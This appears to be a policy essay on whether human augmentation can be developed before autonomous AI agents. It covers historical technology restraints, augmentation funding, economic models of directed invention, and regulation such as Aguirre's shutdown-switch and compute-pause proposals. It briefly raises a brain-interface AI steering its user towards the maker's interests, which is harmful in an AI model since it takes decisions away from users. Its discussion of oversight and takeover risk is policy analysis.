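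But CFCs were unusually easy to replace. People didn't care which gas kept their food cold. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the replacements too. One of them, DuPont, got only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Some producers still cheated. Scientists later detected new emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery, and the ozone layer is still recovering. An imperfect ban was good enough for CFCs, as Bostrom expected, but one illegal superintelligence could do far more damage than illegal CFC production did.

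### Gene splicing and edited children

Biologists have twice tried to hold back their own field. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that modified bacteria might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

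The pause lasted about eight months for most experiments. American funding rules held some back for longer, but the government relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria, and it went on sale in 1982. So Asilomar changed how people did the research much more than when its products arrived. The pause was also short, and the field's leading researchers asked for it before there was an industry to object. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and none of the leading companies did so.

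The restraint on editing embryos has lasted longer. In 2015, three years after scientists showed how to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5. His edits did not match the natural variant that protects some people, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited. A third edited child was born the following year. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

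So the norm failed to stop one determined person, but it held afterward. No rush of imitators followed, and China made its law stricter. Demand was also low, because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Sandberg also attributes the success of bans on human cloning to low demand. The norm will be harder to maintain if editing ever offers something that choosing among embryos can't, such as a gain of 30 IQ points.

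These restraints work against anyone who wants augmentation first. Sandberg also mentions a 1996 American law that denies federal money to research that destroys human embryos. Private and state funders kept this research going, but it lost its largest source of support. Norms and laws have therefore delayed one of the main routes to augmentation, while no similarly strong restraint has delayed autonomous AI.

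### A treaty that the Soviet Union ignored

In 1972 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were among the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on weapons while claiming to develop medicines and vaccines. The institutes tried to use new gene-splicing methods to make germs resist treatment. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

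The treaty banning germ weapons had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, but President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but it wanted both.

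A treaty on AI could fail in the same way. Inspectors may be able to find large data centres, but they would have much more trouble telling whether a permitted laboratory was training a medical model or a general agent. The Soviet case also shows that a treaty can make things worse if honest governments relax because of it while another government continues the banned work in secret.

### Licklider, Engelbart and machine intelligence

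People have argued about whether computers should think for us or help us think since the start of AI research. In 1956 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others held a workshop at Dartmouth College on making machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider instead proposed a close partnership between people and computers, which he hoped would "think as no human brain has ever thought" (quoted in Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, *Participatory AI*, 2025). Licklider had timed his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, through tasks a computer could do, such as finding information and plotting graphs.

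Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded that machines might eventually do the thinking alone, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they wouldn't do much thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". So he wanted augmentation before AI, but he didn't propose holding AI back.

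Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote a detailed plan for "augmenting human intellect", funded by the US Air Force. He wanted to improve people's tools, language, methods and training together, to help them deal with more complex problems. His own team would use each improvement to make the next one.

In October 1962 Licklider took charge of a new computing office at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and he funded both AI and human augmentation. ARPA supported Minsky's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in Pittsburgh. It also paid for time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and from 1963 it supported Engelbart. MIT's Project MAC, which included both time-sharing and Minsky's group, began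 with about $2 million a year, far more than Engelbart's early grants. Robert Taylor found Engelbart more money, first at NASA and later as head of Licklider's old office.

Elmqvist and colleagues write that the two camps developed in parallel but separately until recently. Their aims differed, but they shared much of their funding and technology. McCarthy, for example, was an early champion of time-sharing, which made interactive computers affordable enough for Engelbart's kind of work. ARPA could support both camps without deciding which should come first.

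On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed the results to about a thousand people in San Francisco. For 90 minutes he edited text on a screen with a mouse, which his team had invented, and jumped between linked documents. He also worked on a shared document with a colleague some 30 miles away, whose face appeared on screen by video link. Most of the audience had only used computers by handing over punched cards and waiting for a printout. The demonstration proved that a skilled team could work this way, but it didn't prove that the tools achieved Engelbart's real aim of helping people solve harder problems.

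His laboratory declined in the 1970s for several reasons. The system was powerful but hard to learn, with a five-key device for entering commands as chords. Engelbart thought people should be willing to practise it like a musical instrument, but most potential users were not. It ran on a large shared computer, while many of his younger colleagues wanted small machines of their own. Several of them left for a research centre that the photocopier company Xerox opened in 1970, where Taylor also went to work. Congress was pressing ARPA to show that its projects had military uses, and the agency ended its support in the mid-1970s. SRI sold the system to a commercial company in 1977.

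Personal computing spread anyway. In 1973 the Xerox researchers built the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse and windows, and Apple sold similar ideas to the public with the Macintosh in 1984. Spreadsheets gave businesses a reason to buy personal computers. Customers adopted the parts of Engelbart's system that were easy to learn and saved time, and mostly ignored his plan for improving how groups think. People could likewise buy brain implants for games and messages rather than to improve their judgement.

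In this case augmentation did come first. Hundreds of millions of people had personal computers before AI could hold a sensible conversation. But this was mainly because AI turned out to be much harder than its founders expected. ARPA also cut its spending on AI in the 1970s, so its support for Engelbart's side can't explain a gap of several decades.

Developing tools for thinking first didn't make AI any safer, either. Video games on personal computers created a market for graphics chips, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition system that started the present boom. The web, which spread through personal computers, later supplied most of the text for training language models. Fifty years of tools for thinking therefore also produced much of what developers needed to build autonomous AI, which is the strongest historical warning for anyone who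 wants to put decision support first.

### Which cases historians remember

These examples over-represent successes, because people write books about solar power and other technologies that succeeded. Science|Business contrasts solar power with nuclear fusion, which has received tens of billions of dollars and, by one expert's estimate, is still about 50 years from commercial use. Suppose governments try to speed up 20 technologies and succeed with four. A historian who describes all four successes and four of the failures will make the success rate look like 50 per cent, when it was 20 per cent.

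Evidence about delay has the opposite bias, because if opposition makes a technology too expensive to develop, nobody sees what it would have become. Nielsen suggests that this happened to some kinds of nuclear technology, which might have had great commercial value if people had explored them. But people may also credit a ban with stopping something that hardly anyone wanted. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before anyone had used them in battle, but interest in such weapons appears to have been low.

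We can also almost never check when a technology would have arrived without intervention. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during a rivalry. They show that a government can speed up a technology if it cares enough, but a charity with a few hundred million dollars shouldn't expect the same result.

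### How AI differs

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to develop out of sight, when the rewards are high, and when many parties are involved. AI has features from both lists.

AI's commercial value is the clearest problem. DuPont could replace CFCs with other products for the same customers, but AI is the whole business of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and few of their customers would accept genetic enhancement or brain implants as a substitute. Neither gene splicing in 1974 nor embryo editing in 2015 had an industry to defend it.

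The speed of AI progress makes changing the order harder. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries took another nine to stop production. METR's time horizon for AI agents grew more than twentyfold in 20 months. Drago points out that the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change gave people time to develop renewable energy. There may be much less time to develop tools that augment workers if, as he fears, automation first takes away the wages of the people who would buy them.

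The number of actors varies between parts of the industry. Software is very hard to contain, and Sandberg gives the example of American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which largely failed because anyone could copy the code. A finished AI model is also a file that people can copy. But making the most advanced chips requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nielsen reports that the United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and that a competitor might need more than a decade to catch up. American law has used a similar weak point against online gambling. It left the websites alone but stopped banks from processing their payments, and the American market failed to grow even though some people got round the rule.

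Chips therefore offer a way to slow the largest AI projects, and no equivalent existed for germ weapons or encryption. The opportunity may not last, because competitors can eventually build their own machines and AI may come to need fewer chips.

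## Can funding and law favour augmentation now?

Funders who want to develop augmentation before autonomous AI have very little money compared with the AI industry. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor for the round is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", arguing that greater intelligence would give people another way to keep pace with AI. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). That is more than 75,000 times the top of the fund's range. The comparison is rough, because some of the borrowing may pay for other things and the companies also spend their own profits on AI.

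### Where the money goes

| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's enhancement round | $2–4 million | 2026 |
| Preventive, an embryo-editing company | Nearly $30 million | 2025 |
| Brain-interface companies, from a fund in Beijing | 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) | Not stated |
| US BRAIN Initiative | $429 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Brain-interface companies, from investors | At least $1.8 billion | 2026, to late November |
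| Largest cloud companies, from bonds alone | Over $300 billion | 2026 |

Brain interfaces attract most of the money for augmentation. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists 31 companies that have raised $4.32 billion since they were founded, and the rounds it dates to 2026 come to at least $1.8 billion. Science Corporation, which makes a retinal implant for people losing their sight, raised $630 million of that in two rounds. The second valued the company at $3.5 billion, according to Dina's *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* (2026). Precision Neuroscience raised $250 million in September at a valuation of just over $1 billion, according to Dina's *'The brain can recover'* (2026). Nearly all of these companies are developing treatments, so the total is a poor measure of spending on making healthy people think better.

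Companies that work on embryos have much less funding. 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Preventive's investors include Altman and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Two other American embryo-editing companies closed within a year. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, has since started Origin Genomics to show that correcting disease genes in embryos can be safe enough to justify the risks.

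Public money for brain research has been erratic. The BRAIN Initiative is an American government programme that develops tools for studying the brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* shows that its budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. It rose to $429 million in 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), but $195 million of that came from a 2016 law that provided no money beyond that year. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for 2027. If Congress renewed only the regular funding, the programme would have about $234 million, roughly a third of its 2023 peak.

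In China, by contrast, the government has put brain interfaces into its latest five-year plan and a national venture fund has made them one of its seven priorities, according to 金融界's *Neuralink估值突破420亿美元大关* (2026). Beijing has reserved 1 billion yuan of its 8 billion yuan fund for technology companies for brain interfaces. These figures come from a site that promotes shares in the sector, but private investment also suggests strong interest. Eight Chinese companies in PL Neuro's index have raised about $820 million between them.

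### What a small grant can achieve

TsviBT, who helped the fund assess applications, thinks a few million dollars can matter if it goes to work that nobody else will pay for. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), TsviBT recommends finding well-funded fields that are making progress, then funding the missing piece that would turn their results into strong amplification. Medical funders already pay for gene editing, stem cells and cheap genome sequencing. They have less reason to pay for moving whole chromosomes between cells, or for a test that could distinguish a real rise in intelligence from the effects of practice at taking tests. A grant of $500,000 could support a small team on either problem for a year or two.

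For the same reason, TsviBT is less sure how to help brain interfaces. Neuralink already has a good commercial path, but the field lacks an explanation of how an implant would make someone much more intelligent. TsviBT would like to fund people to work on that question, which costs far less than building devices.

A grant can be excellent value and still leave augmentation far behind AGI. Suppose, to take invented figures, that strong amplification is 40 years away with a budget of $10 million a year, AGI is 5 years away, and each doubling of the augmentation budget makes the work 20 per cent faster. Another $10 million a year would then bring augmentation forward by almost seven years, to year 33, which is still 28 years after AGI.

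To finish within five years, the work would have to go eight times as fast. That would take more than 11 doublings of annual funding, to about $27 billion a year. Even this estimate is too optimistic for reprogenetics, because more money can't make children grow up faster. A small fund can therefore reasonably hope to make augmentation ready for a world that has paused AI, but not to outpace an AI industry that keeps going.

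### How profits direct invention

Larger sums will come only if augmentation looks profitable. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way incentives lead inventors to improve one kind of technology instead of another. In Daron Acemoglu's models, the profit from an invention depends mainly on two things:

profit ∝ price × market size

Price here means the price of whatever the invention helps to produce. Scarcity raises that price, which attracts inventors. Market size means how many people or machines can use the invention. In 2004, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to measure how strongly drug companies respond to market size. They found that a 1 per cent larger market for a type of drug led to about 4 per cent more new drugs of that type.

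The same relation explains why money goes to implants for paralysis and blindness, which patients want badly and insurers may pay for. Estimates of the eventual market vary widely. Alexander, in *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders*, reports hopes of $400 billion in the United States alone, while 金融界 cites a forecast of $6 billion worldwide in 2030. Agents have a much larger potential market, since companies could use them for any work that people now do on a computer.

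Past progress matters too, as it did for car patents. Acemoglu, Aghion and two colleagues included it in a 2012 model of clean and dirty energy. With augmentation (h) in place of clean energy and agents (a) in place of dirty energy, a simplified version of their result is

profit from augmentation research / profit from agent research = (1 + s) × (A_h/A_a)^k

where k = (1 − α)(ε − 1). A_h and A_a measure how advanced each technology is, and s is the subsidy for augmentation research. The symbol ε measures how readily customers switch between the two, and α is the share of income that goes to machines. The simplified version assumes that research is equally likely to succeed in both fields.

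Suppose agents are ten times as advanced as augmentation, ε is 3 and α is one third, so k is 4/3. Research on augmentation then earns less than 5 per cent as much as research on agents, and a subsidy would have to multiply its profits by about 22 to close the gap. If agents were only twice as advanced, the subsidy would have to multiply them by only 2.5. Once augmentation was ahead, it would attract more research without help and the subsidy could end, much as solar power eventually stopped needing subsidies. The model is therefore a strong argument for acting early, and agents have already had several years of very heavy investment.

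The result reverses if customers need the two technologies together. With an ε of 0.5, k is −1/3, and research on the less advanced technology becomes more profitable. Even without a subsidy, augmentation research would earn about twice as much as agent research.

The law could favour augmentation by requiring a qualified person to approve what agents do. A company with very fast agents and slow reviewers would then pay well for anything that made the reviewers better. Such a rule might do more for augmentation than a subsidy, because companies would have a reason to buy augmentation for as long as the rule lasted. However, they would mostly want better screens, summaries and training, since few employers would wait 20 years for a more intelligent reviewer.

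The model also depends on a technology improving gradually and earning money along the way. Implants fit this well because each version can help patients, but strong genetic amplification can't be sold until it works and is safe. Embryo selection is the only partial exception, as it already has paying customers. 凤凰网 reports that Nucleus charges $9,999 for screening and is funding academic research on editing eggs, sperm and embryos. Sales of embryo selection, which offers a small gain, can therefore help fund work on a much larger one.

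### Steering AI towards helping workers

Several economists want governments to favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. Their main concern is wages, but some of their proposals would also support human decisions.

Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a set of proposals in 2023, starting with taxes. American employers pay tax when they hire people but get generous deductions when they buy software. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. If a worker with a good AI tool cost a company $60,000 a year before tax, and an agent that did the same work cost $70,000, taxes of 25 and 5 per cent would bring the worker to $75,000 and the agent to $73,500. The company would choose the agent even though it used more resources. If both rates were 15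 per cent, the worker would cost $69,000 and the agent $80,500.

Equal taxes would remove this distortion, but in work where agents improve quickly, they would protect the worker for a few years at most. If the agent's price halved to $35,000, no plausible tax reform would make the worker cheaper than the agent.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want public grants for tools that extend what workers can do, and a government team of AI experts to advise on which tools to buy for schools and hospitals. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so it could create a large market for systems that show their evidence, record who approved each decision and give that person enough time to check. It could require these features in its contracts without passing a law for everyone else.

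In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments all have too much reason to copy human abilities instead of extending them. People keep some bargaining power while their work is still needed, but once a machine can copy that work they lose this power, and with it their say in how society uses the machine.

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond also studied a tool of the kind he prefers, an AI assistant that suggested replies for customer-support staff to use or ignore. They followed 5,172 staff at one company and found that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with beginners gaining the most. But the assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's best workers. An employer could use the same records to train an agent to replace the tool, so subsidising the tool might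 also help to develop that agent.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied when such steering is worthwhile. If governments could compensate every worker who lost out, they could let companies invent whatever raised output most. In practice compensation is patchy, so it can be better to favour inventions that raise the demand for labour. As machines make labour less valuable, the benefit of steering grows at first, then shrinks because preserving jobs comes to cost more than giving people money. Someone who wants people to stay in control of AI has less reason to stop steering at that point, since cash payments would replace lost wages but wouldn't restore people's role in decisions.

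None of these policies separates safe technology from dangerous technology well. A tax on automation would fall on a warehouse robot that can only move boxes and poses no risk of taking over. A company running agents that act without approval, meanwhile, might create thousands of jobs. To favour augmentation in the sense that matters for AI risk, a tax or grant would have to depend on whether a person makes the decision, and officials would have to check that the person wasn't just clicking "approve".

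### The law on augmentation

Medical regulators weigh a device's benefits against its risks, so a device is easier to approve for sick people than for healthy ones. If an implant causes a serious complication in one patient in 100, regulators may well approve it to let someone who can't speak hold a conversation again, but they almost certainly won't approve it to let a healthy person write emails slightly faster. This is sensible, but it means an implant for enhancement needs both a larger benefit and a much lower risk than anything available now.

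The faster routes to approval are also designed for treating disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives extra help to "breakthrough" devices, but only for conditions that threaten life or cause irreversible disability. PL Neuro lists Neuralink and Paradromics among the companies with that status. Another route, for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year, requires a company to show probable benefit instead of full proof that the device works. According to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026), Science Corporation wants to use this route for its retinal implant, which Germany has already approved. The company argues that the form of macular degeneration affecting both eyes is rare enough to qualify.

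An implant approved for patients could still reach healthy people without separate approval. American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't reviewed, although the manufacturer may not advertise those uses. Many healthy students got stimulant drugs in a similar way, through prescriptions meant for other people. Surgeons would probably be more cautious about operating on healthy people, and insurers would have no reason to pay.

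Many countries ban heritable editing. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on genetic changes to embryos or reproductive cells in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with some exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the FDA's budget to stop the agency from considering any application for a trial of such a pregnancy, so a company can't get permission even with excellent safety data.

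Choosing among embryos is much less restricted in America. No federal regulator has to approve an intelligence score before a clinic uses it, so Nucleus can offer one. CBS News reports that the company also screens for about 2,000 diseases. Nucleus has had more trouble over its advertising than over the test itself. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on an official list. But The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples were getting their embryos' genetic data from clinics and sending it to an American company for ranking. A national ban on choosing by IQ is therefore hard to enforce once parents have the data.

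Laws on brain data are newer and narrower. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado's rule applies only when a company uses the data to identify someone, so it may not cover a headband that estimates the wearer's mood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that ordinary privacy law is not enough, because it controls who sees the data but not how a device influences its user. Some headbands already on sale, for example, read brain waves during sleep and play sounds in response.

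Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving the AI in a brain interface the legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that doctors and lawyers have. A second AI model would check that the first was serving the user. These duties would raise costs somewhat, but they would help keep the interface a form of augmentation, because a device that steers its user towards the maker's interests takes the decision away from the user. A similar duty of loyalty would make sense for chatbots that advise officials.

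### The law on agents

In most of the world, a company can release a general-purpose agent without anyone's permission. Existing rules mostly concern paperwork, particular uses, or compensation after harm occurs.

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law so far. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it sets stricter duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027, to December 2027 and August 2028.

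The Act also classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what they are used for, not by how independently they act. Software that ranks job applicants for a human manager or helps a doctor read a scan can be high-risk, while an agent that writes and runs code for days without supervision may not be. When the postponed duties take effect, they could therefore fall harder on some kinds of decision support than on the agents that worry people most. There are good reasons to protect job applicants and patients, but the Act wasn't designed to favour systems that advise people over systems that act on their own.

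At the federal level, the United States relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Good auditors could find problems that companies have missed, but the commitments don't require a person to approve what an agent does. California has gone further with a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

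British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants an international agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, and he plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. A British law would come later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). This is the closest any of these governments has come to the principle behind augmentation, but it is still only a proposal, and much depends on how "control" is defined.

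Aguirre has the most detailed plan for regulating AI by autonomy. Developers could freely train systems that are strong in only one of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence). For systems strong in two, they would have to register the training and get independent safety audits before release. For systems strong in all three, they would need approval before training began and would have to include a shutdown switch that nobody could remove. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and courts could order a company to stop.

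A user can turn an adviser into an agent with a short program, and his definitions account for this. A system counts as autonomous if someone could "easily" make it carry out long tasks without supervision. It is exempt from strict liability as a "passive" system only if it stays passive even after modest changes.

That closes the loophole but makes augmentation harder, because these definitions would put the best general models in the strictest group even when a company sold them only as advisers. A strict version of the plan would favour narrow tools, such as software that reads mammograms, over the general chatbots that most people now use for advice. Governments may have to accept this, because a rule lenient enough to spare every general adviser would also spare most agents.

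### Which side does regulation slow more?

| Product | What its maker needs before offering it |
|---|---|
| Brain implant for healthy people | Years of trials showing that the benefit outweighs the risk |
| Baby from an edited embryo | A change in the law in most countries that have a policy |
| Embryo ranking by predicted IQ | No federal approval in the US; British clinics may not do it |
| AI adviser for hiring or medicine | EU duties from 2027 or 2028; approval as a medical device for some products |
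| General-purpose agent | No approval in the US; risk assessments in the EU for the largest models |

The law as written is much stricter about implants and heritable editing than about AI agents. The difference also shows in how long products take to reach the market. Neuralink was founded in 2016, first put an implant in a person in 2024 and still can't sell one, while AI companies release new models every few months.

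But for now, augmentation is behind AI agents mainly because of scientific limits, not legal ones. If every restriction on augmentation were lifted, surgeons still wouldn't have an implant that made healthy people better at hard problems, and no clinic could make a healthy baby from a heavily edited stem cell. Restrictions do the most damage indirectly, by discouraging investors and public funders from supporting work that might never lead to a legal product.

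The lack of restrictions on AI agents makes a large practical difference. Suppose developers had to run two years of independent trials before releasing each new agent, as makers of risky medical devices often do. Companies could still use agents internally, so AI research might continue, but customers would get each improvement two years later. Over the next few years, applying rules like those for medical devices to agents would therefore change the order in which the technologies arrive more than removing those rules from implants would.

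Relaxing safety rules for augmentation could also slow its development. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the field slowed for years as regulators and investors pulled back. A death in an enhancement trial on healthy volunteers would probably cause a stronger reaction. TsviBT accepts that a project that ignored public concerns would lose talent, money and legal permission, and would probably fail.

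Some changes could help without lowering safety standards. Congress could let the FDA review applications for heritable editing while leaving it free to reject them. Regulators could tell companies what evidence they would want from a trial in healthy people, including which cognitive tests they would accept. Public agencies could also fund basic research on the epigenetic marks in eggs and sperm, which would help to treat infertility even if nobody used it for enhancement.

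### What one country could do alone

A country can pay for research, change its taxes or buy better decision support for its civil service without other countries' agreement. Much of the benefit would go abroad, since other countries could copy a published method. That makes governments less willing to pay, but it is an advantage to anyone concerned with global safety.

Competition may lead governments to spend more on augmentation. American and Chinese officials both have reasons to want a lead in brain interfaces, and rivalry could speed up implants as it once sped up space travel. It would also encourage each side to keep its best methods secret and to prefer implants with military uses. China's government promotes brain interfaces without holding back AI, so rivalry doesn't by itself put augmentation first.

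Heritable editing is harder to keep within one country. If one government allowed it, parents from elsewhere could travel there, as couples already do for fertility treatment. A country could set a good example by requiring strict trials and long-term monitoring of the children, but another could attract the same parents with lower prices and fewer checks. A scandal there would damage the field everywhere.

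A country that restricts agents on its own loses more and achieves less than it would by acting with others. Suppose a country with a third of the world's demand banned agents that act without approval. Developers of these agents would lose a third of their market. By the market-size relation, the profit from augmentation research would then rise by half relative to research on agents, far less than the 22-fold rise needed in the earlier example. Some companies would also move their work abroad, where rivals could use agents freely.

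The United States is in a stronger position than most countries to limit AI training, because so many AI companies and chip designers are American. Aguirre suggests the president could begin by asking every company that does business there or uses American chips to stop any training run above 10²⁷ operations. No model had used that much computing when he wrote in early 2025. Within about a year, companies would have to register smaller runs, and large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote monitor to keep working. The government would meanwhile invite other countries to follow, and could lift the pause if they refused.

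That last condition makes the plan easier for one country to start, since it wouldn't have to fall behind indefinitely. But a single rival could also end the pause by refusing to join. A president could probably obtain a pause of several months this way, which would be useful for testing agents and writing better rules. Strong amplification needs decades, and a pause that long would require the other countries to agree.
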